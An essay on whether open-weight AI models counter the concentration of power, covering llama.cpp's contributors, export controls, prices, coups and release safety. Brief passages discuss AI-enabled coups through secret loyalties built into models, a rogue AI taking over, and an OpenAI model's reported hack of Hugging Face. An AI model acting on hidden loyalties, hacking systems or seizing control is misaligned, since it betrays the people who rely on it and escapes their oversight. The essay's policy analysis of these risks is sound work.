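Many home users run models with llama.cpp, which Ollama and LM Studio rely on. Georgi Gerganov started the project in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors, without an expensive Nvidia card.

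Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied who has built the project since. They collected 7,681 code changes that the project accepted up to March 2026, sorted them by the part of the program they changed, and worked out each contributor's employer from project membership, email addresses and GitHub profiles. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, as the combined share from companies and the core team grew.

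The program has separate code for 17 kinds of hardware. The code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, received the most changes, about 800, compared with about 420 for Apple's hardware, 280 for Intel's and 130 for Huawei's. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the CUDA code. The core team and others outside Nvidia wrote most of it, and the most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

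Nvidia put more effort into Vulkan, an alternative meant to work on any company's graphics cards. Nvidia's engineers made almost none of the Vulkan changes before late 2024 and about half of them by 2026. One change relied on a feature that only Nvidia's cards have, and another contributor immediately asked for a version that would work on other cards.

The companies that train the models do little of the work of making them run. For the 69 model families with at least five changes, the median number of changes by the model's own developer was zero, and developers made 6.7% of the changes overall. The core team made 34.4%, and people with no identifiable employer made 30.2%. These two groups have a growing workload, since the program supported 104 model families by March 2026.

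In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team behind llama.cpp, the main program for running open-weight models at home, became full-time employees of Hugging Face. Their small company had start-up funding from two investors but no lasting source of income. The program kept its MIT licence. Hugging Face now employs its maintainers, hosts most open-weight models and sets many of the conventions for converting them.

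### Does control move to the infrastructure?

Lee, Li and Widder argue that running models locally lets more people use AI while control moves to hardware companies, Hugging Face and the core maintainers. Their figures support part of this argument.

The fall in individuals' share is weaker evidence than it looks. If the project accepted three times as many changes per quarter as before, individuals would contribute more with a 30% share than they did with 65%. A volunteer who joined the core team would also be counted in the other group while doing the same work. Lee, Li and Widder caution that accepted changes don't measure adoption, revenue or strategic importance.

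Hugging Face also cannot take much away from people who already run models. Anyone may copy llama.cpp and develop it separately, and the files on users' disks would keep working. Other sites offer model files too. Nvidia's special feature speeds up its own cards, but the study gives no evidence that it made other cards slower.

The claim of capture is stronger for future models. A new model with an unusual design won't run until somebody writes code for it, so the people who choose what to work on first influence what home users can run and how soon. A rival copy of the project would need experienced maintainers, and many of them now work for Hugging Face. This gives the company real influence over defaults and timing, but "capture" seems too strong without a case of the company using that influence against users.

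To keep the software independent, Lee, Li and Widder propose an investigation by the American competition authority, public funding for maintenance, and a rule that large model releases include tested code for at least one kind of non-Nvidia hardware. Public funding seems most useful, since llama.cpp moved to Hugging Face because it lacked stable funding.

### What governments can stop

China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, published draft export controls on October 16, 2026 that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Ordinary commercial models such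 as Kimi probably fall outside the ban, but could still contain technology that needs a licence.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt from Beijing's AI export controls, and open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. This protects existing models better than future ones, because officials would seemingly get a chance to refuse the release of an unpublished model that contains restricted technology.

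The draft also covers deploying restricted models abroad, but it does not cover API access. A Chinese developer could therefore find it easier to sell foreigners API access to a model than to let them download it, which would be a reason to keep the model closed.

China's draft export controls on AI technology haven't stopped open-weight releases so far. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, and Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later. The public could comment on the draft until November 15, with a final version to follow, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

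The United States has also considered restricting Chinese models. In June a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which limits what American companies may supply to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had considered banning open weights and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing by mid-October. It describes a mix of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open-weight models.

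A purchasing ban keeps Chinese models out of government offices, but private firms and hobbyists can still use them. Legislation that required approval before release could stop Amazon from publishing a model, but Moonshot could still publish from Beijing and Americans could download the file. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict hosting or use, and a rule on use would be very hard to enforce on private computers. Moonshot's licence fees may make Chinese models easier to restrict, because a government can block payments more easily than copies of a file.

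Restricting chips is probably the stronger way to control supply. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule does not change models that are already public. If it works, it will make future Chinese models harder to train, which will affect everyone who relies on Chinese weights, including Americans.

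### Fully open models

Someone with a model's weights, training data and code could, in principle, build the next version without the original developer. Lambert's examples of developers who publish all three include the American research institute Ai2 with OLMo, Hugging Face with SmolLM, and the Marin project. The K2 Team's models and Switzerland's Apertus are also released this way. Nvidia's Nemotron models come close, with much of their training data public.

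The share of popular models that disclosed their training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to The Decoder. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores suggest that fully open models trail far behind. On DeepSWE it scored 3.7, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 69.2. The gap is smaller on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, where Nemotron scored 78.7 and K3.1 Pro 89.0. On Briefcase-AA, which uses Elo ratings as chess does, Nemotron scored 879 and K3.1 Pro 1,672. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means Nemotron would win about one in a hundred comparisons with K3.1 Pro.

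Nemotron is only a rough guide to fully open models, since it isn't fully open itself and a single model can do unusually badly on one set of tests. But Nvidia has far more money and chips than Ai2 or a university, so most fully open models are unlikely to do much better on long coding tasks.

Models released with their training data and code offer some protection if the leading companies stop publishing. A national computing centre could take the K2 Team's data and code, train on newer text and release an updated model. It would have to pay for the training, and the model would probably be well behind the frontier. A school or small business couldn't do this itself, so it would depend on that centre instead of Moonshot or Alibaba.

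## Whether open weights counter the concentration of power

A national computing centre that updates a published model itself no longer has to wait for Moonshot or Alibaba to do it. But this takes no chips, customers or money away from the leading companies. Whether open weights counter the concentration of power therefore depends on whether "counter" means making others less dependent on model developers or reducing the leading companies' resources.

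Open weights could counter the concentration of power by shrinking the leading companies' share of AI's computing power, revenue and best models, but there is little sign of that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the industry's, and closed models still earn most of the revenue. Open weights could also have a weaker effect, in which the leaders keep their lead but can do less with it because the people they deal with have other options. Most arguments for open weights need only this weaker effect.

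Open weights could limit the power of leading AI companies by lowering prices, giving customers and countries an alternative, letting new developers enter the market, and helping citizens, journalists and small states check stronger actors.

### Prices

A free alternative puts a ceiling on what a closed company can charge. Suppose a law firm gets $100,000 worth of work a year from a closed model, and would get $80,000 worth from an open-weight model that costs $5,000 to use. The firm will switch once the closed model costs more than:

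value of closed model − value of open-weight model + price of open-weight model

This limits the closed company's price to $25,000, compared with $100,000 if the firm had no alternative. The limit is higher for harder work. If the open-weight model were worth only $40,000 to the firm, the closed company could charge up to $65,000.

Another closed model can set the same price ceiling. If a rival's model is worth $95,000 to the firm and costs $20,000, the firm will pay no more than $25,000 whether or not open weights exist. This could explain why Anthropic's prices did not change soon after the strong open-weight releases of summer 2026. Open weights would matter much more if the closed companies merged or all raised their prices, because nobody could withdraw the published files. That protection has value even in years when nobody uses it, so price data would miss it.

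### A way out for customers and countries

Customers of an open-weight model can change hosts without changing models, which customers of a closed model can't do. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 over export controls, a firm that had built its product on it had to find a substitute. A firm that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers doesn't face that risk.

Open weights matter most as an alternative in countries that closed companies don't serve. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (2026) notes that some leading companies block internet addresses from particular countries, and may also refuse credit cards or restrict API access. A hospital there can still download DeepSeek's models, which range from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, but the paper notes that it needs enough computing power. Governments also restrict exports of AI chips, so the countries that most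 need open models may be able to run only the smaller versions.

Leaving one supplier can also mean depending on another. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* quotes Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that adopt Chinese technology to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". A country that downloads a Chinese model can retrain it and run it without any contact with China, which gives Beijing less influence than a closed service would, although most users never change the defaults.

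Restrictions by China and the United States could also cut off the supply of near-frontier open models. In July 2026 Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that such limits would close the main source of free, near-frontier AI while the United States was also restricting its own models.

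### New builders

The evidence is strongest for the claim that open weights help new companies and groups build AI products. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) report in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that American companies once accounted for well over half of all open-weight downloads. Hobbyists, artists and other unaffiliated developers then took over much of the work as image and speech models improved, and Chinese companies expanded rapidly from early 2025. Kaffee and Longpre argue that one repackaged or quantized release can now affect which models people use as much as a major new model can.

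The most important newcomers are probably the Chinese developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best public closed models by months. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, describes openness as a way of catching up in which "everyone is building on top of each other" (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Openness is only part of the explanation, since distillation and published research also help, but a company that starts from its competitors' latest weights needs fewer chips than one that starts from nothing.

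New builders don't necessarily weaken established ones. Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* describes how volunteers built the free operating system GNU/Linux in the hope that it would level the playing field. Every big technology company came to rely on it, while many of the volunteers earned nothing directly from it. The same could happen with open weights, because the cloud companies that rent out chips earn money whichever model their customers run. Even Catalini, who wants AI that no company controls, expects in *Intelligence wants to be free* that the winners will be firms with existing access to customers and the best ways of verifying AI's work.

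### Checking stronger actors

A journalist with 100,000 leaked pages could use a local model to find the important ones without showing them to any company. At 500 tokens a page, the leak would be 50 million tokens. A DGX Spark processing 1,000 tokens per second would finish in about 14 hours, so even a small newsroom could do this.

Open weights also help outsiders check how others use AI. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* (2026) points out that other researchers can retrieve published weights and run them again years later, though an exact repeat also depends on the software, hardware and settings. If a welfare office used a published model to sort claims, a newspaper could run the same model on test cases and look for unfair results. The newspaper would need to know which model the office used and what instructions it gave, and the office might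 not disclose this.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) propose a platform where AI would gather information on which companies lobbied for a law and what changes they wanted. They think AI could give the public something like an intelligence agency's ability to analyse a chosen target. But there is hardly any evidence yet of citizens using open weights to restrain anyone powerful.

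Open weights are also useful to the governments that newspapers scrutinize. Suppose a government can see the messages of 50 million people who each send 50 a day, at 30 tokens each. About 870 DGX Sparks could read those 75 billion tokens a day, and they would cost around $6 million, a small sum for a state. Access to data matters more than access to the model for this kind of work, because a newspaper has only the documents leaked to it, while the government may have everyone's messages.

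### The case for wide access

Drago and Laine worry mainly about incentives. A state that lives off taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, while a state that lives off oil can neglect them. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI able to do any human job would put every powerful actor in the position of the oil state, and that people would lose their bargaining power because nobody would need their labour.

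"The Intelligence Curse" proposes to "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting means preventing AI catastrophes with defensive technology, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Diffusing means spreading AI that makes people more productive, so that many of them gain skills, savings and a stake in AI businesses while their work still has value. Democratising means making institutions answer to citizens before citizens lose their economic weight. Open weights are part of diffusion. A small business could train a model on its own knowledge, and cheap open models would put downward pressure on the labs' prices.

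Drago and Laine give the example of an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year. A company could afford it in place of an employee, but few individuals could. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per test task, so $20,000 buys about 9,500 tasks, and someone can also buy just one. For work that K3.1 Pro can do, open weights have helped to prevent the outcome they feared, in which companies can afford AI workers and most individuals can't.

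Drago and Laine's timetable looks much too slow, however. In 2025 they expected AI to need almost seven years to reach tasks that take a person a month. METR's latest estimate is that AI can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in less than ten months. Drago and Laine required an 80% success rate and METR's figure uses 50%, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of six years. If people have so little time to build up a stake in the AI economy, open weights alone probably can't protect them for long.

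In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, they face either catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. Buterin therefore wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filtering, secure software and cheap tests for disease.

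Buterin's argument gives open weights only conditional support. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI but pay too little attention to defence, because spreading a technology that favours attackers leaves the underlying problem in place. He is just as critical of giving a central authority control for safety's sake, since the authority can itself be the source of the danger. On this view, publishing a model is good if the world's defences can cope with it, and the important question is how to improve those defences.

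In a July 2026 memo, Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that safety comes from participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. According to The Next Web, the reasoning behind such claims is that many independent people find flaws faster than a small, closed team.

That idea works well for ordinary software but less well for weights. Someone who finds a flaw in software can read the code, write a fix and send it to everyone. Outsiders can discover that a model behaves badly, but they can't find the cause by reading billions of numbers, and a fix reaches only the users who install it.

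Z.ai also profits from openness, since its models spread because they are free. Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate. But some people argue against their apparent interests. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, yet its president, Greg Brockman, opposed a ban on Chinese open models that the American government was considering in July (Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

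### Equal weights in unequal hands

Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI systems are still closed in the ways that matter for power. As Lee, Li and Widder summarise this work, even the most open models don't allow meaningful participation as long as a few firms control the computing power needed to train and run AI. The firms that can train large models also rent out the machines others use to run them.

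Whether this objection is right depends largely on what counts as meaningful. Downloading a model gives people almost no say in what the next generation of AI is like, but even a small model is very useful to someone who wants help with work and doesn't want a company reading the text. The objection is therefore strong against claims that open weights spread control over AI's future, but much weaker against claims that they make people less dependent today.

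Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that computers became a decentralising force when they shrank from mainframes to machines people could own. AI is going the other way, because more capable systems need more chips, data and power in ever larger data centres. Drago and Laine hope AI will follow the personal computer's path, with powerful chips in every home.

The model size needed for a given level of ability has been shrinking quickly, so a gaming card can now do what took a data centre a year or so ago. But the frontier keeps moving to bigger machines, and power over other people usually depends on being ahead of them. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) gives the example of solar panels, which anyone can use but only a large group can manufacture, so production stays centralised even when use is widespread. The production of AI chips is centralised in the same way.

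Equal access to weights also arguably favours those who already have more of other resources. Suppose a new open-weight model does a job for $2 that used to take $20 of somebody's time. A person with ten such jobs a year saves $180, and a company with a million of them saves $18 million. The company also has more data to train the model on, and customers to sell the results to. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* (2026) notes that firms controlling both a model and the products around it can make customers more dependent on them. Firms that own the products keep an advantage even when the model is open.

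But open weights should be compared with the same model kept closed. If the model were closed, the company could still buy access, perhaps at a discount, and the developer would have additional power over both the company and the individual. Publishing the weights removes that additional power. Most of the financial gain goes to large customers, while individuals get a smaller gain and more control. This spreads power among more organisations without making individuals equal to them.

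Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns in many tasks, so a user with a hundred times the budget doesn't get a hundred times the result. Drago and Laine note in a footnote that there are exceptions where the winner takes nearly everything, such as financial trading or being first to a discovery, and a slightly better AI can be far more valuable. They know of no general argument for whether the returns to more intelligence increase or diminish. If they mostly increase, cheap open models will protect people much less, because richer competitors will always be able to buy something better.

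### Could open weights prevent a coup?

People who want to seize power have usually needed many others, including soldiers and officials, to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need and let a very small group take over even an established democracy. They worry about leaders replacing human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers building secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on, and a few insiders having exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.

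Open weights do nothing to stop a leader from building a loyal AI workforce, and could make it easier. A closed company can refuse to help, and its employees can speak out, but someone who has the weights can train a model to obey them without anyone's permission.

Open weights help somewhat against secret loyalties, because researchers can test a published model as much as they like without the developer watching. A loyalty that showed itself only in rare circumstances would still be hard to find, especially without the training data. Kaffee and Longpre report that 2025 was the first year in which models released without such data were downloaded more than models meeting basic open-source criteria.

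Open weights most directly address the danger of exclusive access, since other people would have strong AI as well. How much this deters a small group with better unreleased models depends on how far behind everyone else is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that a leader stays ahead by the same ratio if every AI improves exponentially, but that the ratio increases if the growth rate itself rises. He added that a sudden breakthrough could then let the leader find all the next improvements before anyone else.

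METR's measure of task length can illustrate this. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be for a given lag, first at today's doubling time and then if progress sped up:

| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (today) | 1.8 times | 3.8 times |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 times | 15 times |
| 0.9 months | 10 times | 220 times |

For open weights to remain as strong a check on concentrated power as they are now, the lag would have to halve every time the doubling time halved, which is not guaranteed. AI that speeds up AI research would first help the labs with the best unreleased models, and open-weight developers would still need time to train and publish theirs.

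How long a lag is tolerable also depends on how long a group needs to turn better AI into control. If the group needs two years, open weights that lag by seven months leave others time to respond with comparable tools, but if it needs three months, they arrive too late. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but hacking offers some evidence. Anthropic's chosen partners had Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to themselves for about five months and used it for defence. A hostile group could have kept the vulnerabilities it found secret and exploited them, so for this ability even five months may be too long.

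Ordinary citizens would also struggle to use their copies against such a group, which would have far more computing power and might control police, soldiers or communications. Other governments, armed forces, courts and companies are best able to use open weights as a counterweight, because they have computers and some power of their own. Open weights are therefore better at keeping several strong institutions roughly equal in power than at letting the public restrain one of them.

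Making a model public takes away some insiders' lead, but it can also help a would-be usurper by giving many outsiders the same ability. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once open models are very good at hacking, a smaller group with less expertise could disrupt a country's digital systems. If it timed the disruption well, the group wouldn't need overwhelming force.

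### Releases that nobody can undo

The general safety objection to open weights is that nobody can recall a published model and users can strip out its safeguards, so publishing a model with a dangerous ability gives that ability to everyone, including people who want to cause mass harm. A company that keeps its weights private can at least block abusive customers and correct its own mistakes.

The strongest part of the objection is that a developer can delay publishing a model but can't take it back once it is published. This matters more because dangerous abilities are hard to measure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes Beijing trying both to encourage open models and to contain their risks without a reliable way to measure those abilities. The debate picked up again in August, when Z.ai prepared to release an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best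 Western models at cybersecurity (Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears*, 2026).

Supporters of openness reply that attackers will get capable models anyway. After Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues more broadly that restrictions would leave the strongest technology to those with the enormous resources to train their own models and those unscrupulous enough to steal them.

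The reply is convincing about governments and large criminal groups, but less so about individuals with little money or skill, who can't train a model and would struggle to steal one. The letter concerned access to a closed model, so it supports giving defenders access more than it supports publishing weights. Even if attackers eventually obtain the same capability, defenders can use the delay to prepare.

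Drago and Laine accept that misuse could be catastrophic, but fear that locking the technology down would create the concentrated power they want to avoid. Because a disaster would make the public more willing to accept a lockdown, they argue that people who care about liberty should put the most effort into defences like secure software and monitoring for new diseases. They add that it would be harder for a rogue AI to take over a world where many others had capable AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast.

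Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee safety, either. Artzi mentions an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face as one of two recent events that made the debate more urgent. Private weights limit who can deliberately misuse a model, but they do little to prevent the model from causing trouble while its owner is running it.

A compromise is to delay publishing the weights until defenders have had time to prepare. At METR's doubling time, each month of delay makes the tasks frontier models can complete about 21% longer relative to those open-weight models can complete, and a six-month delay makes them more than three times as long. The delay that protects against lone attackers thus weakens the check on whoever has the closed model. It seems most justified for narrow abilities where attack is much easier than defence, and least for models that mainly make office work cheaper.

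Buterin suggests measures that would apply even after a model is released. Users would be legally liable for harm they cause with AI, and so might the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, large AI chips could stop working unless international bodies approved them every week. This would allow a temporary pause that cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% without affecting consumer laptops, so people could still run open models at home, but nobody could run them on a huge scale. Because the scheme would itself give a few bodies extraordinary power, Buterin wants to require approval from three of them, at least one of which must have no military ties.

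### Other remedies

Several policies could work alongside open weights or replace them. The table judges them by the same four channels:

| Remedy | Prices | Way out | New builders | Checking stronger actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Ceiling on closed prices | Strong for existing models | Strong, until they need large training runs | Some, with a lag |
| Public computing power | Cheaper for eligible users | Good, but depends on the state | Good for research and adapting models | Weak against the state that pays |
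| Competition law | Can prevent mergers that raise prices | Can make switching easier | Can stop incumbents from shutting them out | Indirect |
| Guaranteed access to closed models | Helps only if the terms cover price | Weak, because the owner keeps the model | Limited by the owner's terms | Strong if it includes unreleased models |

Open weights can be free to download, but running them takes computing power, which public centres can provide. The Dutch university services show that a few chips can serve many people, but competing with the leading developers would take far more. Renting 1,000 H100 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $26 million a year and provide less than 0.1% of the computing power that OpenAI used in December 2025. A public centre on this scale could run open models and adapt them for hospitals or languages with few speakers, but it couldn't train a frontier model,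 so it would still need somebody else to publish one.

Competition law deals with the companies' other advantages, such as their control of cloud services, chips and customers. Chatham House finds it telling that a market regulator, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gave an early warning about concentration in AI in April 2024, when AI policy debates often ignored the problem. Regulators can block a merger or an exclusive deal, which no model release can do, but they are slow. During a two-year case, the length of task that frontier models can handle would grow about a hundredfold at METR's current rate. Drago and Laine therefore want faster courts and legislatures.

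Guaranteed access would oblige the owners of closed models to serve particular groups on fair terms. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access. This could do more against a coup than open weights can, because those parties would get the systems without a lag. The owner could also still fix the model and cut off anyone who misused it.

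But a company that can cut off misusers can also cut off critics. A government could order it to suspend a journalist or a foreign state, as export controls interrupted access to Claude Fable 5. The company might also see everything its critics typed. Drago and Laine mention confidential computing, which lets customers verify that a data centre can't read their work. That could protect what journalists type, but not their access. An older open-weight model running on a newspaper's own machine would protect both, so even a newspaper with guaranteed access would have reason to keep one.
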